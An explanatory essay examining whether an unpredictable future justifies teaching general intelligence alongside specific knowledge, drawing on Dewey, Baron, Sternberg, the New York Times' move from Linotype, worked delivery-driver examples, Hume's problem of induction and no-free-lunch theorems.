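# General Intelligence and Preparation for Unforeseen Environments

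## What is the argument for general intelligence from an unpredictable future?

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many subjects and situations, rather than in just one. Psychologists have long connected it with adaptation. Sternberg and Kaufman write in *Human Abilities* that experts who defined intelligence for a 1921 symposium stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to the environment. One old reason for valuing general intelligence is that parents and teachers prepare children for lives that stretch decades ahead, and cannot know every fact and skill those lives will demand. Children therefore seem to need more than answers to known problems. Philosophers, psychologists, anthropologists and economists have all worked on parts of this reasoning, mostly separately.

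The printers of the *New York Times* are an example. From the late nineteenth century, the newspaper's type came mainly from Linotype machines. The operator typed a line of text, each keystroke released the mould of a letter, and the machine then poured liquid metal into the row of moulds to cast the line as one piece (Library of Congress, *The Linotype*, 2022). The keys were ordered by how often printers used each letter (Open Culture, *The End of an Era*, 2015), so the first two columns read "etaoin shrdlu", and operators ran through them to mark a faulty line. Other printers assembled the metal into pages. In *Good Night, Gutenberg* (1978), Fleischman described what a supermarket advertisement required: perhaps six typefaces in six sizes, engravings of pork chops and nylon stockings, a roast turkey, and a border around the coupons, all spaced so exactly that the page would lock.

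On the night of July 1, 1978, the *New York Times* printed from hot metal for the last time, ending what its reporter David Dunlap counted as 127 years of handset and machine-cast type. Computers replaced its last 61 Linotype machines. One printer told a documentary crew that the knowledge from his 26 years was now "all locked up in a little box now called a computer", as quoted by Open Culture. Another retired that day because he did not want to learn the new process, according to the People's Graphic Design Archive entry on *Farewell ETAOIN SHRDLU*. If the first printer spent all 26 years in the trade, he entered it around 1952. Computers began to reach printing in the 1960s, so whoever trained him could hardly have prepared him to use them.

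### The argument in steps

Here, a person's environment means the conditions that determine which actions achieve that person's goals. A commuter's environment includes the timetable and the ticket price, so it changes when the railway cancels the 7:40 train, even if the street outside looks the same. An environment is unforeseen when the people who prepared someone did not anticipate it and so could not teach for it. Everyone in the composing room knew what was coming by the summer of 1978, but the change still counts as unforeseen because people knew so little about it when the training took place.

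Specific knowledge consists of facts and skills that are useful in a limited range of environments, such as knowing which shelf of the local shop holds the flour. A routine is a learned way of acting that a person can follow without knowing why it works, such as salting aubergines before frying them because a parent always did. This may work well while aubergines are bitter, but if growers breed the bitterness out, a cook who never knew what the salt was for cannot work out that the step is now unnecessary.

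With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. People will meet environments that their teachers cannot foresee.
2. Specific knowledge helps only in the environments that it fits.
3. So specific knowledge alone cannot prepare people fully for the environments they will meet.
4. So people also need abilities that help in many environments.

The argument supports adding general intelligence to specific knowledge, not replacing it. Some of what a person knows usually remains useful when the environment changes. Once printers stopped using metal type, a compositor's feel for whether a page of it would lock was worthless, but his eye for arranging a crowded advertisement presumably kept some value, and his ability to read and spell kept nearly all of its value. The premise that specific knowledge helps only where it fits therefore applies most strongly to the narrowest kinds.

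The weakest step in the argument is between the last two statements. Even if specific knowledge falls short, it doesn't follow that general abilities exist or that they make up the shortfall. For instance, someone could teach people the new trade when it arrives.

### Dewey's version

The American philosopher John Dewey gave an early, clear statement of the argument in *My Pedagogic Creed*, published in a magazine for teachers in January 1897. He discussed two competing definitions of education. On the psychological definition, education develops the powers of the mind, and opponents objected that this leaves out what the powers are for. On the social definition, education adjusts the child to civilisation, and opponents objected that this sacrifices the child's freedom to a social position others have already chosen. Dewey thought each objection was sound when the definition it addressed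 was taken alone. He then argued that democracy and modern industry had made it impossible to foretell definitely what civilisation would be in twenty years, and therefore impossible to prepare a child for "any precise set of conditions". He concluded that the only adjustment still possible was to give children full possession of their own powers.

He was fairly definite about what that meant. The child should gain command of himself and the ready use of all his capacities, with eye, ear and hand as tools. He should be able to grasp the conditions he has to work under, and learn to act economically and efficiently. Of these, judgment is the most directly relevant to an unforeseen environment, because a person who can find out what a new situation requires does not need a teacher to have described it.

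In the same text, Dewey ties this preparation to ordinary life rather than to isolated mental exercises. He gives cooking, sewing and manual training a central place in the school, and he calls it a fundamental fallacy to try to develop reasoning apart from choosing and arranging means in action. He also describes the child as an heir to the accumulated resources of civilisation.

The word "definitely" matters in Dewey's premise, because people can know a good deal about the general character of future conditions without knowing the details. A teacher in 1897 could not have described the world of 1917 in detail, but could have said with some confidence that adults would need to read, count, cook and deal with their neighbours. Dewey's reasoning does not show how a school should divide its time between what it can predict and what it cannot.

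The creed also seems to contradict itself. Dewey explains what it means to prepare a child for future life, and shortly afterwards writes that education is a process of living and not a preparation for future living. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he argued at length that education should leave people better able to cope with later demands, but that teachers go wrong when they make the distant future the main motive for present work. Children feel little urgency about a remote goal, so they make less effort and put things off. Teachers start to measure them against what the average pupil should become, and lose sight of what each pupil can do. And because the future does not motivate anyone by itself, schools fall back on rewards and punishments. Dewey concluded that if a school makes full use of the child's present abilities, the future will take care of itself. He derived this from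 his theory of growth, not from a comparison of pupils taught in the two ways, so it is a proposal about teaching that would need testing.

Growth, in that theory, depends on what he called plasticity, the ability to retain something from one experience that helps with later difficulties. He compared a chick with a baby. The chick pecks accurately within hours of hatching, while the baby needs about six months to judge whether an object is within reach. But the chick's skill is like a railway ticket, good for one route only. The baby has to try out many combinations of movements, and so gains control that it can vary with circumstances. It also picks up methods that are useful elsewhere, and "learns to learn". Habits, Dewey argued, become routine to the extent that people stop thinking about them, and since environments change, a fixed way of acting "becomes disastrous at some critical moment".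 A society in which changes spread quickly must therefore teach its members initiative and adaptability, or the changes will overwhelm them.

Dewey plainly stated the argument from an unpredictable future, but he rejected the simplest account of what follows from it, which is that schools should train memory, attention and observation directly, as an athlete trains a muscle. That theory was then known as formal discipline. Dewey argued that nobody has an ability to remember in general, only an ability to remember something. A pupil who drills spelling by staring at the forms of words gets better at noticing the forms of words, and perhaps at nothing else. Dewey kept the phrase "general education" for activities that are broad and keep changing direction. He compared them to a game, where no two moves are quite alike, and contrasted this with pulling a fixed weight in a gymnasium.

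### What counts as a general ability

A general ability here means a capacity or disposition that helps across many subjects, goals and environments. For example, being able to keep several things in mind at once helps in following a recipe, comparing two phone contracts and playing cards.

The two terms in that definition differ in whether a person can control them. A capacity is a limit on mental performance that a person cannot change at will, such as how many digits of a telephone number they can hold in mind. A thinking disposition is a habit of thought under the person's control, such as making a point of reading the worst reviews of a car they already want before buying it. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, list perceptual speed and working memory (the store that holds information while a person uses it) among the capacities. Their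 dispositions include collecting information before making up one's mind and thinking about future consequences before acting. Many writers reserve the word "intelligence" for capacities. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (2018), also includes dispositions, because he defines intelligence roughly as a set of potentially general traits that help people achieve their rational goals, whatever those are.

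A thought experiment of Baron's, which Stanovich develops in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (2018), helps explain why the difference matters. Suppose that everyone in North America took a harmless pill at bedtime and woke with room for one more item in working memory. Stanovich expects that people would go on choosing the same ineffective medical treatments and making the same poor financial decisions, only more efficiently. This is a conjecture about the next morning. Over twenty years, a larger working memory might let people learn more, and some of what they learned might improve their decisions. Still, the example illustrates how someone with plenty of capacity could respond badly to a changed environment because they weren't inclined to ask whether their old way of doing things still worked.

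Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is learned knowledge and skill. A traveller relies heavily on fluid intelligence to work out an unfamiliar ticket machine with labels in a language she cannot read, and mostly on crystallized intelligence to do a crossword at home. According to investment theory, which *Relationship between Thinking Dispositions, Working Memory, and Critical Thinking Ability in Adolescents* (2024) takes as a starting point, people gain knowledge when intellectual effort directs their fluid intelligence to particular subjects. Crystallized intelligence can also be general, since literacy is learned but is useful in almost every environment that a modern adult enters.

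### Three claims that people run together

People discussing the unpredictable future tend to conflate three claims: that general ability is useful, that it is more useful than specific knowledge, and that schools can teach it. A person can accept any one of them and doubt the other two.

There is good evidence that general ability is useful in at least some settings. Tests of general cognitive ability have reliably predicted performance in school and at work, according to *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* (2023), a review of research. They may predict other parts of life less well. The review describes a study that compared scores on a test of critical thinking with a list of 134 bad outcomes, including unprotected sex and regretted posts on social media. People with better scores had fewer of them (a correlation of −0.33, or about a ninth of the variation between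 people), and the scores predicted better outcomes even after researchers accounted for general cognitive ability. But schools and workplaces are mostly environments that somebody foresaw and prepared people for, so success there does not show how the same people would fare after an unexpected change.

Whether general ability is *more* useful than specific knowledge depends on the task. A patient with a burst appendix is better off with a surgeon who has removed hundreds of appendixes than with a brilliant physicist. The two also work together. Baron, who cares more than most about the quality of thinking, grants that good thinking is more effective when the thinker knows the subject. To decide whether to spend the next hour of teaching on general ability or specific knowledge, a school would have to know how often environments change, how much old knowledge survives each change, and how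 quickly people can learn what is new. The numbered argument contains none of these quantities. Its conclusion, that people *also* need general abilities, is compatible with giving nine-tenths of the timetable to facts and particular skills.

Dewey's argument also requires that general ability can be taught, since he tells teachers what to train. If general ability were like height in basketball, useful but impossible to coach, an unpredictable future would be a reason to admire it or to select for it when hiring, but not to change any lessons. Some abilities seem more teachable than others. People cannot enlarge a capacity by deciding to, although that alone does not rule out slow effects of schooling. Dispositions are under a person's control and so seem easier to influence. Baron mentions a short training module that had some short-term success in reducing overconfidence, but that is a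 narrow result and far from preparing anyone for conditions twenty years away.

### Stable societies

The argument's first premise is about what teachers can foresee, which may vary by time and place. Dewey tied his version to democracy and modern industry, which suggests that he thought earlier conditions were easier to predict. In *Democracy and Education* he came close to making an exception for "static societies", where education could consist mainly of teaching children the adults' habits and knowledge. If earlier generations did live much as their parents had, as the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead also supposed, inherited routines might once have been nearly all the preparation anyone needed.

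Dewey's definition does not quite settle who falls under the exception, however. He calls a society static when it measures value by how well established custom is maintained, which describes what its people want. The argument depends instead on whether their conditions stayed the same, and a community that reveres its customs can still meet drought, disease, migration or invasion. Whether any society's conditions were stable enough, for long enough, for its routines to suffice is a question of historical fact. The answer determines whether the first premise holds for human beings in general or only for those born in recent centuries.

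## Does it follow that people need general abilities?

Even if specific knowledge leaves a gap in people's preparation, something other than general ability might fill it. A hiker whose map covers only half of a walk could bring a second map, go with a companion who knows the way, or turn back early. The gap may also be impossible to fill, since people sometimes meet conditions that no ability of theirs could have got them through.

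The argument needs two more premises to reach its conclusion. The first is that general abilities exist and help people in environments that nobody prepared them for. The second is that the alternatives, such as wider knowledge or expert advice, either are insufficient or depend on general ability themselves.

### Baron's definition of intelligence

In *Rationality and Intelligence* (1985), Baron defined intelligence as the potentially general traits that help people achieve their rational goals, whatever those are. He wanted the definition to fit the way psychologists use the word without reducing intelligence to whatever intelligence tests measure. A trait counts as general if its definition does not tie it to one kind of task or one subject. Perseverance is general because a person can persevere with a crossword or a tax return, while knowing how to bleed a radiator is tied to a single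 task.

The word "potentially" leaves open whether people show a trait consistently across tasks. Someone who perseveres with crosswords may give up on a tax return within minutes. Baron treats whether such consistency exists, and why it might, as a matter for research. A disposition might transfer from one task to another through learning, while a capacity such as mental speed might depend on the same biology in every task.

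For this reason the definition does not assume g, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Baron complains that psychologists often use g to avoid defining intelligence, because if all the tests correlate, it seems not to matter much which one they use. His definition would still hold if perseverance, mental speed and open-mindedness turned out to be unrelated. People would then have several general abilities instead of one, which would not weaken the argument from an unpredictable future.

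The phrase about goals also supports the argument. Parents cannot foresee what their daughter will want at forty or what work she will find, and a trait that served only one goal would be as risky a preparation as knowledge that fitted only one environment. In a related thought experiment in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Baron's book (online edition 2009), readers must specify the intellectual traits of the president of the United States but cannot specify any of the president's beliefs or knowledge. A teacher preparing a child for unknown conditions is in a similar position. Baron does not usually argue from an unpredictable future, though, and in *Why teach thinking?* (1993), and again in 2018, rested the case for teaching good thinking on common errors of judgment and on people's dependence on experts.

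Baron includes dispositions because they fit the definition and because they influence nearly everything that people recognise as intelligent behaviour. To exclude them, psychologists would have to measure capacities alone, which they do only in experiments. Ordinary tests measure capacities and dispositions together. In many problem-solving tasks, people who take longer get more answers right, whereas differences in mental speed alone would produce the opposite pattern. Part of a good score therefore probably reflects a willingness to keep checking.

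Some psychologists distinguish intelligence from rationality. The handbook chapter *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) gives them different places in its model of the mind to explain why people who are high in one are not always high in the other. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since anything that helps across many environments counts here as a general ability, whether or not it should be called "intelligence". But a school that looked only at test scores might miss traits that matter a good deal when conditions change. *Intelligence in the Wild* reviews proposals that intelligent behaviour in everyday life depends in considerable part on dispositions, because outside a test nobody tells people which task to attempt. A cook may go on salting aubergines that are no longer bitter, for example, because nobody has pointed out that there is a problem.

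### Thinking as search and inference

To decide which dispositions help, Baron needed an account of good thinking for any subject. He proposes that thinking starts from a doubt about what to do, believe or value. The thinker then searches for possibilities, evidence and goals, and makes inferences from what they find.

Suppose a tenant finds a damp patch on her bedroom wall. The possibilities are a leaking pipe, condensation and rain coming through the brick. The evidence includes whether the patch grows after a shower or after a storm. Her goals might be to spend little, stop the damp for good and stay on friendly terms with the landlord, and they determine how much each piece of evidence counts for or against a given repair. Searching and inferring usually alternate. If the patch grows during a dry week, she drops the rain explanation and goes back to check the pipes.

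Baron's short article *Actively Open-minded Thinking* sets three standards for this process. The search should be thorough enough for the question, the search and the inferences should be fair to all the possibilities, and the thinker's confidence should match the thinking that went into the conclusion. He calls thinking that meets these standards actively open-minded because people have to work against their bias towards ideas they already favour. A thorough search need not be endless, but it is worth continuing when the thinker is unsure, the matter is important and there is a good chance of finding something.

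Experiments described in Baron's 1993 essay suggest that people often fail to search fairly even when they could. David Perkins, an education researcher, asked people to list arguments about a public question, such as whether their state should require shops to take back glass bottles for recycling. They listed far more arguments for their own side. When he pressed them for more, they gave mostly arguments for the other side, so they had known these but hadn't looked for them. In other studies, researchers asked some people to think of reasons why their first judgment might be right, and others to think of reasons why it might be wrong. Thinking of reasons in favour typically made no difference, presumably because people do that anyway. Thinking of reasons against reduced unjustified certainty about factual questions and made business students less over-optimistic about their chances of job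 offers.

The same habit helped with quite different questions, as a general ability should. But the researchers told people when to use it, whereas someone in a changed environment would have to think of using it without being told.

The other common error Baron describes bears even more directly on routines. People pick up rules that work in most situations and go on using them where they don't, because they never understood what the rules were for. The psychologist Max Wertheimer found this among pupils who had learned that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height. The rule works because one can cut a triangle off one end, move it to the other and get a rectangle. The pupils also applied it to figures that can't be turned into a rectangle this way, and got wrong answers. Baron recommends searching for the goal behind the rule. A pupil who does this can see when a rule no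 longer fits, even if nobody has taught her the right one.

### What a routine is worth

How much general ability someone needs depends partly on how likely the expected environment is. In a made-up example, a driver has one month to prepare for a delivery job. The company will probably send him to Leeds, and he can spend the month either memorising routes there or learning to read maps. Memorising routes would let him deliver 10 parcels an hour in Leeds but none in any other town, while map reading would let him deliver 6 an hour in any town. Map reading is much narrower than reasoning, but it can stand in for general ability here because it works in every town.

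Let *p* be the probability that the driver goes to Leeds. Memorising the routes yields an average of 10*p* parcels an hour and map reading yields 6, so memorising is better only if *p* is above 0.6. Uncertainty by itself therefore does not favour general ability. If *p* is 0.8, a driver who memorised the routes has a one in five chance of delivering nothing, but still averages 8 parcels an hour, compared with 6 for map reading.

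The threshold falls if some of the specific knowledge is useful elsewhere. Suppose practising in Leeds also teaches the driver to load a van in a sensible order, which is worth 3 parcels an hour in any other town. Learning the routes then yields 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is more than 6 whenever *p* is above about 0.43.

An average also doesn't show how much harm a single zero can do. A farmer whose only crop fails may starve before the next harvest. If the expected weather has a 90% chance of arriving each year, independently of other years, the chance of getting it ten years in a row is only about 35%. Someone who cannot survive a single zero may reasonably prefer a steady 6, even when the routine has the higher average.

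With a second month of training, the driver could learn both skills and deliver 10 parcels an hour in Leeds and 6 elsewhere, an average of 6 + 4*p*. This is at least as good as either skill alone, but he would go another month without wages. For a driver who already knows the routes, map reading adds an average of 6(1 − *p*) parcels an hour. If *p* is 0.9, that is 0.6 of a parcel an hour, which may not justify the lost wages. So even the modest conclusion that people *also* need general abilities depends on what they must give up to acquire them.

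If he has only one month, he can split it between the two skills. The result depends on how quickly he learns each skill. Suppose two weeks of study bring 80% of the benefit of four. Splitting the month then gives him 8 parcels an hour in Leeds and 4.8 elsewhere, which beats specialising in either skill when *p* is between about 0.38 and 0.71.

| Probability of Leeds | Routes only | Maps only | Two weeks on each | A full month on each |
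|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 9.6 |

If instead two weeks brought only half the benefit of four, splitting the month would never be the best choice.

The last two columns hold only if the driver knows when he has left Leeds. He almost certainly would, but Wertheimer's pupils applied the wrong rule because they did not notice that the figure had changed in the way that mattered. If a person notices a change only half the time and otherwise keeps to the old routine, general ability adds half as much to the routine as it would if he always noticed. This is a good reason to count dispositions, as Baron does.

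### Environments that nobody can list

The driver could at least have listed other towns. But whoever trained the compositors of the *New York Times* around 1950 could hardly have assigned a probability to computers laying out pages, because he would first have had to think of that possibility.

Learning more routines helps only up to a limit when some environments are missing from the list. Suppose the driver memorises routes through every town he can name. If the chance that he must deliver in a town he has not thought of is above 0.4, he still delivers fewer than 6 parcels an hour on average, so he would do better by learning to read a map.

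But that calculation assumes that map reading also yields 6 parcels an hour in the unnamed towns, and nobody can know that about places nobody has thought of. One of them may have no maps. The driver can still work out how many parcels an hour map reading would need to average outside Leeds to beat the routes. If it yields 6 in Leeds, it has to average more than 4 elsewhere when the chance of Leeds is one half, and more than 16 when the chance is 0.8.

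*The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) describes domain-general mechanisms, mental processes that work on many kinds of problem, as "fallible but powerful tools" for humans and animals in uncertain and novel environments. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the novelty of the environments. People can only estimate how useful general ability will be in the next unforeseen environment from how useful it was to others in earlier ones, and the next may be of a different kind.

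### A large stock of varied knowledge

A school might respond to an uncertain future by teaching a little of everything. If the driver were equally likely to go to any of ten towns, he would have to memorise seven of them to do better than he would by reading a map. With six, he would do equally well. Whether this plan is sensible depends on how long he takes to memorise each town.

On one view, wide knowledge is part of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. Humphreys (1994) defined intelligence as the whole repertoire of intellectual skills and knowledge that a person has acquired by a given time. If he is right, a school that teaches a little of everything is already raising general intelligence by enlarging that repertoire. His definition settles what to call the result, but not whether an extra hour is better spent on chemistry or on the habit of looking for objections.

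Breadth also has a practical limit. Baron suggests that one person in the Middle Ages might have been able to learn all the scholarship worth learning, but that today nobody can master more than a small fraction. A person with a large stock also still has to pick out the right item. This does not always take judgment, since a driver who sees the sign for Bradford can start on the Bradford routes. In an unforeseen environment, though, no teacher has linked the situation to an item in the stock. A pupil who knows six formulas for area and meets an unfamiliar shape has to work out which of them applies, if any. So even a person with broad knowledge seems to need some general ability in the most unfamiliar situations.

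### Help from experts and institutions

Most people deal with most surprises by asking someone for help. A householder with a burst pipe can call a plumber without needing to know anything about solder. Relying on others is a serious alternative to general ability, because a town of a thousand people who each know a different trade can cope with far more environments than any one of them could.

Baron agrees that people have to depend on others. In principle anyone who can use a library can look things up, but understanding some public questions takes the equivalent of a graduate degree in economics or chemistry. The householder must then choose whom to believe. Psychologists have found that experts sort problems by the kind of solution they need and carry out some steps faster and more automatically than novices do. Baron expects the same would be true of expert and novice astrologers, so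 fluency is a poor guide. Confidence can also mislead, since people who ignore objections to their view often sound surer than people who have weighed them. He suggests asking how a field reached its conclusions, and in particular whether its members look for one another's mistakes. If they do, outsiders can reasonably trust the result without repeating the work.

A high-school history lesson that Baron describes shows what such judgment involves. According to the pupils' textbook, the American Revolutionary War began when the English fired a volley that killed eight patriots. Their teacher, Kevin O'Reilly, compared this with a passage by Winston Churchill in which "someone fired" amid the confusion. He then handed out all the known eyewitness accounts. They conflict, and nobody can be certain from them who fired first, but some versions are more probable than others. To judge them, pupils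 could consider each witness's politics, how well the account agreed with the rest, and how long the witness had waited before giving it. The same considerations would help someone decide which of two mechanics to believe when they disagree about an engine noise.

People can sometimes trust experts by routine. A patient who goes to a licensed doctor leaves the judging to the licensing board, which works well while there is a board and the problem falls within its field. But suppose the water in a village starts to taste of metal, and the doctor, the chemist from the nearby mine and a neighbour who read something online each explain it differently. The villagers cannot rely on a licence to decide whom to believe. In Baron's view, though, citizens can recognise what they do not know and work out which authorities deserve trust without being very "smart" in the usual sense.

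Even experts' specific knowledge may not fit an environment that nobody foresaw, and someone then has to work out what will. That could be one person in ten thousand, as long as the others can recognise a good answer and adopt it. So "people need general abilities" could mean that every person needs them or only that a society needs some members who have them. Dewey's aim was closer to the first, since he wanted every child to have full command of their powers. The unpredictability of the future gives stronger support to the second claim, and to the claim that everyone else needs a modest amount of judgment.

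### Changing the environment or leaving it

People can also respond to a poor fit with their environment without acquiring anything new. Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, distinguishes adaptation in the narrow sense (changing oneself to fit the environment) from shaping (changing the environment to fit oneself) and selection (finding or creating another environment). A commuter whose 7:40 train is discontinued can get up earlier, campaign to bring the train back, or take a job within walking distance of home.

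Shaping an environment to fit specific knowledge can keep that knowledge useful. Computer makers kept the typewriter's arrangement of keys, so typists did not have to learn a new one. Linotype operators who moved to computers did, because the makers did not keep their "etaoin shrdlu" arrangement. Selecting the environment can also keep specific knowledge useful. If the driver can refuse every posting outside Leeds, *p* rises to 1 and he does not need maps.

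Both strategies often call for general judgment. Someone deciding whether to emigrate has to compare her home with a place where she has never lived, and the new country will probably contain surprises too. But a person can also move because her cousins did, or run from a flood because everyone else is running. Leaving is therefore an alternative to general ability in some cases, though some people can't leave because they lack money or the border is closed.

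Changing an environment can also produce a new one that people didn't foresee. Sternberg points out that human beings were intelligent enough to create antibiotics but have since made them less effective by overusing them. He concludes that the intelligence that tests measure does not guarantee adaptation. His examples mostly concern harm to the species as a whole, though, so they don't show that the individuals involved were bad at pursuing their own goals.

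The claim that people need general ability has content only if the same trait helps with different choices. Calling every good choice an exercise of "general judgment" would make the claim true by definition. If people who choose doctors well were no better than others at choosing mechanics, financial advisers or countries, then each alternative would rely on its own special skill. Baron's word "potentially" allows for that result, and only evidence can rule it out.

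### The objection that reasoning needs knowledge

Critics of teaching people to reason often reply that reasoning requires knowledge of the subject. The tenant with the damp wall would make no progress if she had never heard of condensation. Baron rightly grants this. The point is compatible with the argument from an unpredictable future, which requires only that specific knowledge be insufficient, not that it be unnecessary.

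Sternberg's work with the Yup'ik, an indigenous people of Alaska, illustrates how much specific knowledge can matter. He reports that Yup'ik children could drive a dog sled scores of miles between fishing villages, across frozen tundra with no obvious landmarks, and that most of their teachers would have died trying. He also holds that some processes of intelligence are the same in every culture, such as recognising a problem, forming a strategy and checking whether it works. The teachers presumably had those processes, but would have needed more than that to make the same journey in winter.

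The philosopher John McPeck goes further in *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, arguing that critical thinking consists mainly of knowledge of particular fields and has little if anything to do with "general reasoning skills". If that were so, there would be almost nothing general to add to specific knowledge, and the argument that people need general abilities would fail.

Perkins's experiment counts against the strongest form of this view. The people who listed arguments about bottles knew no more after he pressed them than before, but their thinking became fairer once they searched for arguments more fairly. Something other than knowledge must have made the difference. The experiment is weaker evidence that they would have reached better conclusions, since people can list more arguments and still decide badly.

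Baron also concedes to McPeck that what counts as evidence varies between fields. Agreement with intuition is sometimes an important argument in linguistics and philosophy, but not in physics, and medical researchers have to accept less certainty than experimental physicists do. He therefore describes actively open-minded thinking as a general schema that people have to fill in for each subject. A newcomer who follows it will know to look for alternatives and for evidence against her first idea, but she will not yet know what good evidence in that field looks like.

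She can find out, though, and Baron thinks that good thinking also helps people to acquire the knowledge they lack. The value of general ability therefore depends on how much time people have to learn. Suppose that a driver using a map delivers only 1 parcel an hour in his first week in any town, while he learns where the one-way streets are, and 6 an hour after that. Over a posting of fifty weeks he averages 5.9, and the routes need a probability of 0.59 to match this, almost the same as before. If the posting lasts a single week, they need only 0.1. General ability is therefore worth most in new conditions that last long enough for people to learn about them. It is worth much less in a sudden emergency, where a drilled routine may be the better preparation even if it has only a small chance of being the right one.

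## Can one ability serve in every environment?

A driver who learns a town's one-way streets in his first week expects them to run the same way in his second. Everyone who learns from experience makes a similar assumption, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) what could justify it. Bread has nourished people in the past, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Logic does not guarantee this, because people can imagine an identical loaf that is poisonous without contradicting themselves. Pointing out that the future has resembled the past so far does not help either, because that argument uses past experience to show that past experience is reliable.

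Hume's problem applies to general ability as well as to routines, although routines usually depend on stronger assumptions. A cook who salts aubergines by habit relies on every future aubergine being bitter, while a cook who tastes a slice first relies only on that slice resembling the rest of the aubergine. The second cook's assumption holds in more environments, but it is still an assumption about the world, and without it she could learn nothing about the rest from the slice.

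Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that nobody can prove a prediction infallible. He defines intelligence as a general capacity to adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An adaptive system favors the conclusions its experience better supports and revises them as evidence arrives. Wang thinks learning from experience needs no other justification. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't fully answer Hume, because adapting to past evidence helps only if the future resembles the past in some respect.

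### No free lunch

Machine learning theorists later expressed a similar worry mathematically. Suppose a commuter whose bus was late today wants to predict whether it will be late on each of the next three days. There are eight possible patterns of late and on-time days. If all eight are equally likely, every prediction method gets 1.5 days right on average.

| What happens | Always predict "late" | Copy the day before | Reverse the day before |
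|---|---|---|---|
| late, late, late | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| late, late, on time | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| late, on time, late | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| late, on time, on time | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| on time, late, late | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| on time, late, on time | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| on time, on time, late | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| on time, on time, on time | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A cleverer method would not help. Each day, the bus is late in half of the patterns still possible, whatever the commuter has seen so far. Each guess has an even chance of being right, so any method averages 1.5 correct guesses out of three. Ten years of timetable records would not help either if they left the eight patterns equally likely.

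Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved much more general results and drew an odd consequence from them. Researchers often use cross-validation to choose between methods. They hold back some of the data and keep the method that makes the fewest mistakes on it. Wolpert imagined "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that makes the most. Loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation on new cases in as many possible worlds as it does worse.

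A companion result applies to searching for the best option rather than predicting. According to *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), any advantage a search method has on one class of problems is offset by its performance on another. For instance, a hiker in fog can usually find high ground by walking uphill, because the land next to a high place tends to be high. If every arrangement of heights were equally likely, knowing the height under her feet would not help her predict the height a metre away, so walking uphill would work no better than checking places at random.

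### What the theorems allow

The theorems rule out a method that is best over all logically possible worlds when each counts equally, but a method could still be useful in most of the worlds that people might plausibly enter, if those worlds share some structure.

If a town's bus has an 80% chance of doing what it did the day before, a commuter who predicts that it will repeat the previous day will be right 80% of the time, and one who predicts the opposite will be right 20% of the time. In a second town, the bus has an 80% chance of doing the opposite of what it did the day before, so the two figures swap. A newcomer who doesn't know which town she is in can compare each of eleven days with the day before it and adopt whichever rule would have done better. She will pick the right rule about 99% of the time, so on average she will predict about 79% of later days correctly in either town.

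Her method is more general than copying or reversing, but it still depends on each town sticking to its pattern. In a town where the driver tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to set off late, she would be right half the time, as would anyone else.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, treats a set of equally likely problems, each of which can be pictured as a landscape where the height of a location is the value of a possible solution. All search methods must perform equally well on average only if the set also contains every landscape made by shuffling the heights of any landscape in it. Shuffling Switzerland metre by metre, for example, would produce a field of spikes unlike any real terrain. Even with three drawers that may each hold a coin, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements meet this condition. Igel and Toussaint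 conclude that real problems probably don't meet it either. Some methods can therefore do better than others on real problems, but the result doesn't show which methods do better or by how much.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that if the theorems described the real world, general learning would be futile, which contradicts our experience. Hume could reply that this argument again relies on experience. But his doubt doesn't support routines, because the commuter who always predicts "late" also averages 1.5. Someone who gives up on general ability for Hume's reasons must also give up on specific knowledge.

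An unforeseen environment is also much less strange than a world drawn at random from all possible worlds. The computers that replaced Linotypes surprised the people who had trained the printers, but the computers still used the alphabet, and their commands worked the same way from one day to the next.

"General" has to mean broad, not universal. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), a paper about testing AI systems, makes this point using physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, and people have also used them to climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, but even a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus.

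### Adding up every environment

To say that one ability is broader than another, someone has to decide how much each environment counts. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed many definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

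Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything seen and done so far and gives the next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1, so that no single environment can pay out without limit.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
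- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

In one example, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the agent should always guess one, which is right half the time. But if the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and the agent can find out by keeping count of the results. The agent's expected winnings are its value, V, in this one environment out of infinitely many.

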